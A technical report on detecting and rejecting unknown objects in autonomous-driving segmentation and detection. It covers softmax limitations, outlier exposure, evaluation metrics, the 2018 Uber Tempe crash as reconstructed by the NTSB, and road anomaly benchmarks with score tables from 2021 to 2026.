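# Rejecting unknown objects in driving scene segmentation and detection

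## Closed-set perception and what it means to reject an object

In a self-driving car or a driver-assistance system, perception software turns camera images and laser measurements into a description of where the drivable surface, other vehicles and people are, and what kind of thing each one is. The planning software uses this description to steer and brake. Neural networks do much of the perception work, and developers train them on a fixed list of classes such as road, car, pedestrian and traffic sign. Roads also contain things that are on no such list, such as a mattress fallen from a roof rack, a deer, or a chain across a driveway. To reject an object is to mark it as belonging to none of the listed classes instead of assigning it to one of them.

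### Three ways of labelling a road scene

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a predefined set. The standard training data for driving come from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from European cities, and most segmentation networks for driving learn its 19 evaluation classes (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021, *SegmentMeIfYouCan*). The output does not separate individual objects, so two parked cars that touch form a single "car" region. Researchers score each class by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in either. The mean over all classes is the mIoU.

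Object detection draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. The class lists are again short. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) lists 20 classes for Pascal VOC and 80 for MS-COCO, the two standard datasets of everyday photographs. Unlike a segmentation network, a detector does not have to label the whole image. Most candidate regions contain nothing of interest, so the detector assigns them to "background" and draws no box.

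A LiDAR sensor times the return of laser pulses to measure the positions of points in space, which together form a point cloud. Segmenting the cloud means assigning a class to each point, as image segmentation does for each pixel. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a road dataset recorded with a 128-beam LiDAR and six cameras, uses 19 known classes for this task. A point keeps its measured position whatever class it receives, so a mislabelled crate still has a shape in the data. However, the points are sparse, and a small, distant object may return only a handful.

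### Why the model has to name something

All of these networks classify in much the same way. For each pixel, point or box the network computes one raw score per class, a logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*_K))

A closed-set model's class probabilities add up to 1 by construction, and the model outputs the most probable class. If a mattress is lying on the road, a closed-set segmentation network has no output for "mattress" or "something else", so it divides all the probability among road, car, wall and the other known classes. Even if it spreads the probability almost evenly over 19 classes, giving each about 5%, the pixel is still labeled with whichever class is slightly higher than the rest.

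Softmax often spreads probability unevenly across the classes, and its output depends only on the differences between logits. If the logit for road is 6 higher than each of the eighteen others, road receives 96% of the probability, whether its own logit is high or low. The 96% therefore means that the patch resembles road much more than it resembles any other class, but the patch may still not resemble road closely.

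The closed-set assumption is that everything a model will meet belongs to a class in its training labels. A closed-set model must give every pixel, point or box one of those classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a tiger in a street that a then state-of-the-art segmentation network labelled "person" with high confidence. Detectors can also label a region as background, but they still make this kind of error. Joseph and colleagues cite an earlier test by Dhamija and co-workers in which leading detectors put unknown objects into known classes, often with very high probability. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) argues that more training on background cannot solve the problem, because developers can supply negative examples only of things they have thought of and cannot train a system against classes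 that are absent from training.

### Three wrong outcomes

A closed-set model can go wrong over the mattress in three ways, and they differ in what reaches the planner.

1. The model labels the mattress as road. The planner then receives free surface where there is an obstacle.
2. A detector drops the mattress as background. No box appears, and so far as the detector's output goes the lane is empty. Training encourages this, because unlabelled objects in the training images count as background.
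3. The model gives the mattress a known class, as happened to the tiger. The planner at least has something to avoid, but it may predict the wrong motion, since cars drive off and mattresses do not.

The third outcome is usually the least bad, but it can still cause harm. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, note that avoiding an animal calls for a different response from avoiding lost cargo. The common measures of rejection do not separate the three outcomes, because they record only whether a method flagged the unknown pixels, not which label it gave the ones it missed. Sensing an object also does not ensure that the car responds to it correctly. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car detected something ahead, but its software did not treat it as an obstacle.

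### Scores, thresholds and stand-in unknowns

Most methods keep the closed-set model and add a second output, an anomaly score for each pixel, point or region that is higher where an unknown object is more likely. The simplest score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. It needs no new training, and *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) starts from it. A pixel whose most likely class has a probability of 30% scores 0.70. The mattress pixel, which the model classifies as road with 96% probability, scores only 0.04, so this baseline fails on confident mistakes, the ones that matter most.

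A threshold turns scores into decisions. Yan and colleagues label points that score above a fixed value "outlier" and let all others keep their closed-set class. How to set the threshold is an unsolved practical problem. By default, the evaluation software of Chan and colleagues picks the value that best balances hits and false alarms on the labelled test pixels themselves. Shoeb and colleagues object that in deployment there are seldom enough labelled unknown objects to calibrate on, and that for some methods the useful scores span such a narrow range that a small shift in the threshold changes the results considerably. Yan and colleagues set the threshold on validation drives and keep it fixed for the test drives. This is closer to practice, but it still requires labelled unknown objects recorded with the same sensors.

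Outlier exposure also changes the training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned image classifiers with a second dataset of outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes. The training objective adds a weighted penalty on the outliers to the ordinary loss on known examples, and that penalty is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The aim is for the network to be similarly unconfident on kinds of outlier that were not in its training data. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the share of ordinary images falsely flagged when the threshold was set to catch 95% of outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The choice of training outliers matters, because when the team used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and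 detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

For road scenes, the usual method is to paste objects into training images. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) cut them out of COCO photographs and placed them at random on Cityscapes images. Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of such training on one network. On a benchmark of real obstacles, average precision (a 0-to-100 measure of how well the scores single out unknown pixels, defined below) rose from 42.7 to 81.5, while mIoU on the known classes fell by about 2 points from 83. They call this loss undesirable because known objects are far more common on the road than unknown ones.

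Training a network on outliers also raises doubt about whether the objects it later rejects still count as unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues address this in the laboratory by keeping the exposure data and the test data disjoint. That check isn't possible on the road, because nobody can list in advance every object that might fall off a lorry. The network may have learned something general about objects that do not belong in a scene, or only what COCO cut-outs look like.

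### Four tasks with overlapping names

Anomaly segmentation only marks the pixels or points that belong to unknown objects. This report follows Chan and colleagues in using "anomaly" to mean an object that fits no class in the training data, so a car in a new colour is not an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues instead use the word for rare members of known classes and call objects outside those classes out-of-distribution. Even with the terms defined, the line between known and unknown objects is not sharp, since it is unclear whether a rickshaw or a van belongs to the class "car".

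Open-set segmentation gives every pixel or point either a known class or the label "unknown". This joint output matters because rejection errors also affect the known classes. If the anomaly score wrongly flags a car door, the class "car" loses those pixels, and if it misses a mattress on the road, the class "road" gains pixels that are not road. Testing the known classes with rejection switched off reveals neither error. *DenseHybrid* (2022) therefore introduced open-IoU, which is the usual IoU with both kinds of error counted, at a threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels. The gap between ordinary mIoU and mean open-IoU measures how much imperfect rejection degrades segmentation of the known classes.

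Open-set object detection originally meant detecting known objects without mistaking unknown ones for them. Later work also tries to draw boxes around the unknown objects. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that this second problem is ill-posed, because a detector has to judge what deserves a box, and nobody can specify that beforehand for arbitrary unknown things. It is unclear, for example, whether a car's tyre or side mirror counts as an object. They propose limiting the unknowns to a family that the known classes share, such as traffic signs the detector has not seen before. This makes the task measurable but leaves out objects such as a mattress, which shares no obvious family with cars and pedestrians.

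Yan and colleagues instead use position to define outliers. They label an object outside the 19 classes as an outlier if it stands on the drivable surface or right beside it, but not if it is farther off, as a bench or a bus shelter might be. This rule seems more useful for a car, since it ties the definition to the danger of hitting the object.

Open-world object detection, as Joseph and colleagues define it, adds learning over time. The detector labels unfamiliar objects "unknown", a person chooses which new classes to add and supplies labelled examples, and the detector learns these classes without retraining from scratch or forgetting the old ones. The cycle then repeats. Only the first step helps a car respond to an unfamiliar object already in front of it, such as a mattress.

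### Two measures and a base rate

Nearly all the evaluations report average precision (AP) and the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). Recall is the share of unknown pixels that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. Lowering the threshold raises recall and generally lowers precision. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds. Perfect scores give an AP of 100%, and random scores give an AP roughly equal to the share of unknown pixels in the data. FPR95 is the share of known-class pixels that a method falsely flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Better methods have a higher AP and a lower FPR95.

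A method with an FPR95 of 1% can still have low precision, because known pixels can greatly outnumber unknown ones. In an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, about 2.1 million in all, an unknown object that fills 0.1% of the image covers about 2,100 pixels. At 95% recall, the method correctly flags about 2,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 2.1 million, which is about 21,000 pixels of road, building and sky. Only about 2,000 of the roughly 23,000 flagged pixels are unknown, so precision is about 9%.

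If π is the share of unknown pixels and *F* is the false positive rate, precision at 95% recall is 0.95π / (0.95π + (1 − π)*F*). The table applies this formula to the example and to the two datasets of Chan and colleagues, using the pixel shares they list. In RoadAnomaly21, unknown objects can appear anywhere in the image and are often large. In RoadObstacle21, they are small, and only the road area is evaluated.

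| Scene | Unknown share of scored pixels | Precision at *F* = 5% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, whole image | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 6% | 23% | 74% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14% | 76% | 94% | 99% |

At the same false positive rate of 1%, most alarms are true in the last row and false in the first. This is why Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP and reject measures built on the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of recall against false positive rate. That curve does not change with the proportion of unknown pixels, so it can look excellent while most alarms are false. They report FPR95 next to AP because a safety case depends on how a method performs when it has to detect nearly all unknown pixels.

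FPR95 and AP can diverge widely. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 4.7% but an AP of only 37.2% for a method that redraws the scene and compares it with the photograph. The best method in their first round had an FPR95 of 0.8% and an AP of 85.1%. Even for that method, the formula gives a precision of only about a quarter at 95% recall. Its AP can still be 85% because AP averages precision over all levels of recall, and detecting the last few percent of unknown pixels produces by far the most false alarms.

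Benchmarks also overstate precision for ordinary driving. Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one unknown object, whereas most frames from an ordinary drive contain none. In those frames every flagged pixel is a false alarm, and a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 21,000 of them per frame. Their effect on the planner depends on how they are arranged. Scattered specks are easy to filter out, but a solid patch the size of a dog in the middle of the lane is not, which is one reason newer benchmarks count connected regions as well as single pixels.

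## Tempe, 2018: a car that registered an unknown object and did not treat it as an obstacle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at close to 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and in that time the software repeatedly labelled her "other", its class for objects it could not identify.

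The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed these labels from the car's logs. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the technical account, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash. Herzberg was not strictly an unknown object, because "pedestrian" was one of the system's classes. But the software never gave her that label and rejected her for part of the time, so the logs show what a planner did with a rejected object on a public road.

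### From a label to a predicted path

The system used lidar, radar and cameras to find objects. It tracked each one, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already seen it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the system normally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed its motion plan.

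The system assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other", because without identifying an object it could not predict which way the object would tend to travel. It treated the object's current position as fixed and did not count the object as a possible obstacle unless that position was directly in the car's path. This rule is reasonable for stationary objects, such as a crate at the roadside, but poor for moving ones.

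Under a second rule, which applied to all classes, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it changed the object's label. It could build up a history of sideways movement for an object crossing the road only while the label stayed the same, and after each change it treated the object as if it had just appeared.

Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either, but the system could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The analysis in the NTSB's final report contradicts this, stating that the system could identify pedestrians but had no built-in expectation that one might cross mid-block.

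### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the log, and its distances come from summing the recorded speeds over time. They are within about 3 m of the two distances the NTSB gives, 107 m at 5.6 seconds and 74 m at 3.9 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 102 m | other (lidar, as from here on) | static |
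| 4.2 | 82 m | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 76 m | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 4 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |

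Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system never predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's path, whichever label it gave her. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary in a different lane. When it relabelled her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it discarded her tracking history, so it treated her as stationary at first and then as traffic moving parallel to the car.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labeled the pedestrian "other" again, but she was now partly in the car's lane, so the rule for unknown objects made her an obstacle. The software still treated her as stationary and planned to steer to the right of her. Because she was walking from left to right, that plan was no longer possible within 0.3 seconds.

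A much simpler prediction, a straight line through two of Herzberg's positions, would have worked better. She was about 3 m from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, whose edge is about 6 m from the median, going by the lane widths in the final report. She had therefore walked about 3 m in 1.7 seconds, a brisk pace. At that pace she would reach the car's lane, another 4 m on, about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the lidar detected her there. The straight line would have predicted the conflict while the car was still roughly 75 m away, regardless of how the system classified her.

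Commenters disagreed on this point under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a post on Brad Templeton's site 4brad. One held that any tracked trajectory, regardless of the label, would have revealed a collision course in plenty of time to brake. Another answered that a tracker must first match the object it detects now to the one it detected a moment ago, which is difficult without good classification, especially for a bicycle seen from the side. The comments carry little authority, but the difficulty is real. Uber's later software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which overcame at least part of the problem.

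The log also gives a reason for caution about the first commenter's argument. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a little history to use, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, in line with the goal for a vehicle or a bicycle. That history covered at most 0.3 seconds, in which she had walked about half a metre. A longer history might have outweighed the goal, but we can't tell from the log.

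### How much room the car had

Uber limited the system's automatic braking to 7 m/s². A car that slows from speed *v* at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At Uber's limit, a car traveling at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) would stop in 20.1² / (2 × 7), or about 29 m.

The car had more than its stopping distance left at every step until 1.5 seconds before impact, when about 28 m remained. The first "other" label came at 102 m, three and a half times the stopping distance. At 3.9 seconds before impact, when the straight-line prediction would have been available, a steady deceleration of about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped the car before it reached her. That deceleration is well below the limit and would not have counted as an emergency under Uber's rules.

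The 29 m figure is optimistic because it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Uber also capped the rate at which deceleration could change at 5 m/s³. Under that cap, deceleration took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so stopping from 45 mph took about 42 m. To stop within its own limits, the system therefore had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact, when it labeled the object "bicycle" and predicted a path along the left lane.

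### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To stop in the remaining 22 m, the car would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit but below the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the car could achieve on that stretch of road.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking or jerk beyond its set limits. When the system detected one, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of this delay. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system braked. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but did not apply maximum braking just to reduce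 the severity of the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the system, still in development, detected a hazard that did not exist and might have made the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. The concern was legitimate, because a needless hard stop endangers whoever is driving behind, and real emergencies are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them, as they can with unknown pixels. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking contributed to any of these.

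However, the delay applied to every emergency alike, so it did not separate false alarms from true ones. A commenter on 4brad thought that a pause of 100 to 300 milliseconds might be defensible as a second look at the data, but that a full second was far too long. Commenters in the same discussion broadly agreed that the delay probably did not cause the collision, since by then very little could have prevented it. The arithmetic supports this for Uber's own brakes. If they had started at 1.2 seconds under the 5 m/s³ cap, the car would still have hit at roughly 30 to 35 mph, compared with the logged 39 mph.

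The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done considerably better, but Uber had switched it off in autonomous mode because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement for the investigation. In 17, the factory system avoided the collision by delaying the car long enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system is designed to detect a short list of objects (vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals), so its results provide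 little evidence about objects outside a system's known classes.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the threshold for emergency braking at 6.5 m/s², figures that the final report replaced. It also reported Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

### The operator and the probable cause

Uber's design relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies. Footage from the inward-facing camera shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

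The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her. It cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention the software's handling of unknown objects, but the findings fault Uber for not managing the risk created by the system's known limitations, including its failure to classify Herzberg or predict her path.

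The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. Her lawyers later gave a different account of her phone use. They claimed she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

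The operator's distraction matters mostly because it removed a safeguard on the planner. The rule of ignoring unknown objects outside the car's path was tolerable only if somebody was watching the ones that moved.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and raised the jerk cap to 20 m/s³. The higher cap shortens the stopping distance from 45 mph by about 10 m, from about 42 m to about 32 m. Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to a different frequency.

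Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is weak evidence about the original problem, because a car on a short loop at 25 mph has more time to confirm what it detects than a car at 45 mph.

Only the retained history bears directly on objects that the system cannot name. In Tempe the lidar had already detected an unidentified object on the roadway at 102 m, so a better anomaly score would have added little. The failure came afterwards, when the planner treated the unknown object as stationary. It could instead have allowed for movement in any direction and slowed until the object's track was clear. But a car that slowed for every harmless roadside object labelled "other" might be undrivable, and the investigators do not report how often the system applied that label to such objects. In an earlier incident, one of Uber's cars had struck a bent bollard that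 leaned into its lane. A bollard fits none of the three named classes, but the NTSB does not say how the software labelled it.

Uber re-ran the Tempe sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. In that simulation, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away. The test therefore did not show what the revised planner would have done if the software had again labelled her "other", and the investigators' list of changes does not include a goal for that class.

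## SegmentMeIfYouCan and the other road anomaly benchmarks

The Tempe logs cover one object on one night. Researchers compare methods over hundreds of objects using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images with agreed scoring rules. The main one for camera images is SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Chan and colleagues published in 2021 with two test sets. The best published AP on each set has since risen from about 85 to above 95. This is real progress on these images, but there are only 427 of them, and in one set most of each image does not count towards the score.

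### Where the images and objects come from

Lost and Found, from 2016, is the oldest of the sets still in use. It shows small obstacles on German roads and uses the same recording setup as Cityscapes. Its test part has 1,203 video frames from only 13 scenes, with nine types of object. The labels count children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles, so a network that correctly recognised a child as a person would lose points. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children or bicycles and some with wrong labels, which left 1,043.

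Fishyscapes (Blum and colleagues, 2019) has two sets. The first reuses Lost and Found frames with corrected labels, and the second, Fishyscapes Static, pastes objects from Pascal VOC photographs onto Cityscapes scenes. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, count 100 validation images in the first set and 30 in the second. StreetHazards (2019) is also synthetic. Its companion, BDD-Anomaly, has 810 real photographs from the United States, but its "unknown" objects are three classes from an ordinary driving dataset. RoadAnomaly (2019) has photographs of real unusual objects such as animals, rocks and debris. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, count only 60 images and 21 types of object in it.

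Chan and colleagues built their first dataset, RoadAnomaly21, from RoadAnomaly by dropping poor images, correcting labels and adding 68 new photographs from the web, for a total of 100 images. Each image shows a different scene, and none of the objects were staged. The objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image.

For the second set, RoadObstacle21, the team put objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them from different distances. With 105 images from an earlier project, the set has 327 images from eight scenes. The team also took 85 images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left these out of their experiments because the conditions differ so much from the training data. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger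 and Maag, 2026) gives the size as 412 images, which is 327 plus 85. But the softmax baseline it lists has the same score as in 2021, so the results are probably still computed on the 327 images.

| Dataset | Images | Object types | Where the objects come from | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test (2016) | 1,203 | 9 | small obstacles on German roads | clear |
| BDD-Anomaly, test (2019) | 810 | 3 | classes of a US driving dataset | clear, rain, snow, night |
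| RoadAnomaly (2019) | 60 | 21 | photographs of animals, rocks, debris | clear |
| RoadAnomaly21, test (2021) | 100 | 26 | web photographs from around the world | clear, snow |
| RoadObstacle21, test (2021) | 327 | 31 | placed on the road by the researchers | clear, snow, night |
| ClimaOoD, test (2025) | 1,200 | 93 | drawn by an image generator | clear, cloud, rain, fog, snow, night |

Chan and colleagues publish the images of both their sets but keep the labels private, and a server scores submitted predictions. This makes it harder to tune a method to the labels than with Lost and Found, whose labels are public. The team also released 10 labelled images in the style of the first set and 30 in the style of the second for checking software.

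### Which pixels count

Both SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets label each pixel as anomaly (or obstacle), not anomaly, or void. The score excludes void pixels, so a method can flag them without penalty.

The known classes in RoadAnomaly21 are the 19 Cityscapes classes. Annotators marked doubtful cases as void, along with things outside these classes that are of little interest in a street scene, such as mountains, background water and street lights. Only about 4% of the pixels are void, so methods are evaluated on nearly the whole image.

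RoadObstacle21 has a simpler rule, which doesn't require deciding whether, for example, a van counts as a car. Drivable surface is "not obstacle", even where it looks unusual, and any object surrounded by road is an obstacle. Everything beyond the road is void, which excludes 61% of the pixels from scoring, compared with 85% in Lost and Found.

Scoring only the road makes sense because the car needs to know whether the road ahead is free. But de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, object that it hides false alarms that would occur in a car that processes the full image. They found that the AP of PixOOD, a method that looks for image patches unlike any known class, falls sharply on Lost and Found when the whole frame is scored. RoadAnomaly21 also covers sky and buildings, so their description of road-only scoring as common to all the standard benchmarks is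 too general.

A planner can ignore alarms off the road only if it knows where the road is. The benchmark's labels supply the outline of the road, but in a car the software has to find it, possibly with an unknown object in the way. Varghese and colleagues' method finds the road by giving SAM 2, a general segmentation model, a few points low in the image that are normally road. They warn that an obstacle close to the car can lie on one of those points. Road-only scoring also leaves out a deer on the verge until it steps onto the road.

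Void labels can hide errors in RoadAnomaly21 as well. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) shows examples of its detector flagging distant mountains as anomalies. Mountains are void in RoadAnomaly21, so such false alarms do not lower a detector's score there.

Neither set has labels for the individual known classes, so neither can be used to measure how much rejection worsens the segmentation of cars and pedestrians. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) provides images with labels for both the 19 known classes and anomalies.

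### Counting objects instead of pixels

AP counts pixels, so large objects dominate it. An object that fills 40% of a RoadAnomaly21 image counts as much as 80 objects that fill 0.5% each. Chan and colleagues therefore added measures that give every object the same weight.

These measures work on components, which are connected patches of pixels with the same label. For a labelled component *k*, let *P* be all the predicted components that touch it, taken together, and let *A* be the pixels that belong to other labelled components. The adjusted overlap is

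sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|

Without *A* this would be the ordinary IoU. The adjustment matters when two objects lie close together and a method covers both with one predicted region. If the objects are equal in size, ordinary IoU gives each a score of about 0.5, whereas sIoU gives each a score close to 1. The team considers it more important for a car to detect every anomalous region than to separate neighboring objects.

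A labelled component counts as found if its sIoU is above a threshold *τ*. For false alarms the benchmark uses the positive predictive value, the share of a predicted component that lies on labelled objects, and a predicted component counts as false if this share is *τ* or less. With TP components found, FN missed and FP false ones,

F1(*τ*) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

and the mean F1 averages this over the eleven values of *τ* from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

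Suppose a road has one crate of 20,000 pixels and four bricks of 200 pixels each. Method A marks 19,000 pixels of the crate, misses every brick and adds five false patches of 100 pixels each. Method B marks all four bricks exactly but only half of the crate, and raises no false alarms.

| | Pixel recall | Pixel precision | Pixel F1 | Objects found | False patches | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
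| Method A | 91% | 97% | 94% | 1 of 5 | 5 | 18% |
| Method B | 52% | 100% | 68% | 4 or 5 of 5, depending on *τ* | 0 | 94% |

Method A scores much better than method B when measured by pixels, but much worse when measured by objects. Method B would be more useful to a planner, because detecting half of a crate is enough reason to stop.

Real methods show the same gap between pixel and component scores. The best one in the first round was maximised entropy, a form of outlier exposure that uses images from a separate dataset as stand-in unknowns. Its pixel F1 was 80% on RoadObstacle21 and 77% on RoadAnomaly21, but its mean F1 over components was only 54% and 35%. On RoadObstacle21 at *τ* = 0.5, it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and produced 158 false patches.

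However, component scores depend heavily on how the network's output is post-processed. Varghese and colleagues tested their method on Street Obstacle Sequences, a set of 20 videos with 1,129 labelled frames. Its pixel AP was 93.3, but its mean F1 was only 2.9. The team then removed from the output the car's own bonnet, patches of fewer than 200 pixels, and patches that a depth estimate showed to be flush with the road, such as manhole covers. The mean F1 rose to 33.7, while the pixel scores did not change. Deleting the small patches alone raised the mean F1 to 23.0.

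The two measures can also rank methods differently. Of the seven methods in their comparison on these videos, the one with the lowest AP (85.2) has the second-highest mean F1 (50.4). AP seems a fair measure of the information in the scores, but mean F1 better reflects what a planner would receive. Reporting only AP leaves the quality of that output unknown. Mu and colleagues, who have the highest AP on RoadAnomaly21 in the table below, report no component scores.

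Some researchers think even component-level scoring is too coarse. *OoDIS* (2024) relabels the test images of SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes so that every object is separate, and scores methods on how well they outline or box each one. Existing methods achieved only moderate results. On CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) leaderboard for the box task, the best score in December 2024 was 36.2, and an entry under the name Mask2Anomaly scored 1.2. Mask2Anomaly's pixel-level AP is 88.7 on RoadAnomaly21 and 93.3 on RoadObstacle21.

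A car can brake for two boxes that are merged into one patch, because it can treat them as one obstacle. But to predict where a moving object is going, the car has to track that object from frame to frame, as the software in Tempe should have done, and a merged patch may not be enough for that.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The 2021 scores in this table come from Chan and colleagues. The later ones come from Mu and colleagues, who submitted their method, LARAD, for scoring against the withheld labels and listed published scores for the other methods. The second column shows whether a method trains on stand-ins for unknown objects, which may be pasted, generated or taken from other images.

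| Method | Stand-in unknowns in training | RoadAnomaly21 AP | FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2021 baseline) | no | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Image resynthesis (2021 baseline) | no | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Maximised entropy (2021 baseline) | yes | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| RbA (2023) | yes | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| UNO (2024) | yes | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
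| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | yes | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| UEM (2025) | yes | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
| PixOOD (2026) | no | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| LARAD (2026) | yes | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

Five methods have an AP above 90 on both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, and all five train on stand-in unknown objects. LARAD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly21 but the lowest of the five on RoadObstacle21.

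The fall in false alarms on RoadObstacle21 is perhaps more important than the rise in AP. At 95% recall, precision has risen from about 25% for maximised entropy to about 80% for a method with an FPR95 of 0.07%. But an image in this set has about 810,000 road pixels, so that method still wrongly flags roughly 570 pixels per image, over a quarter of the area of an average obstacle.

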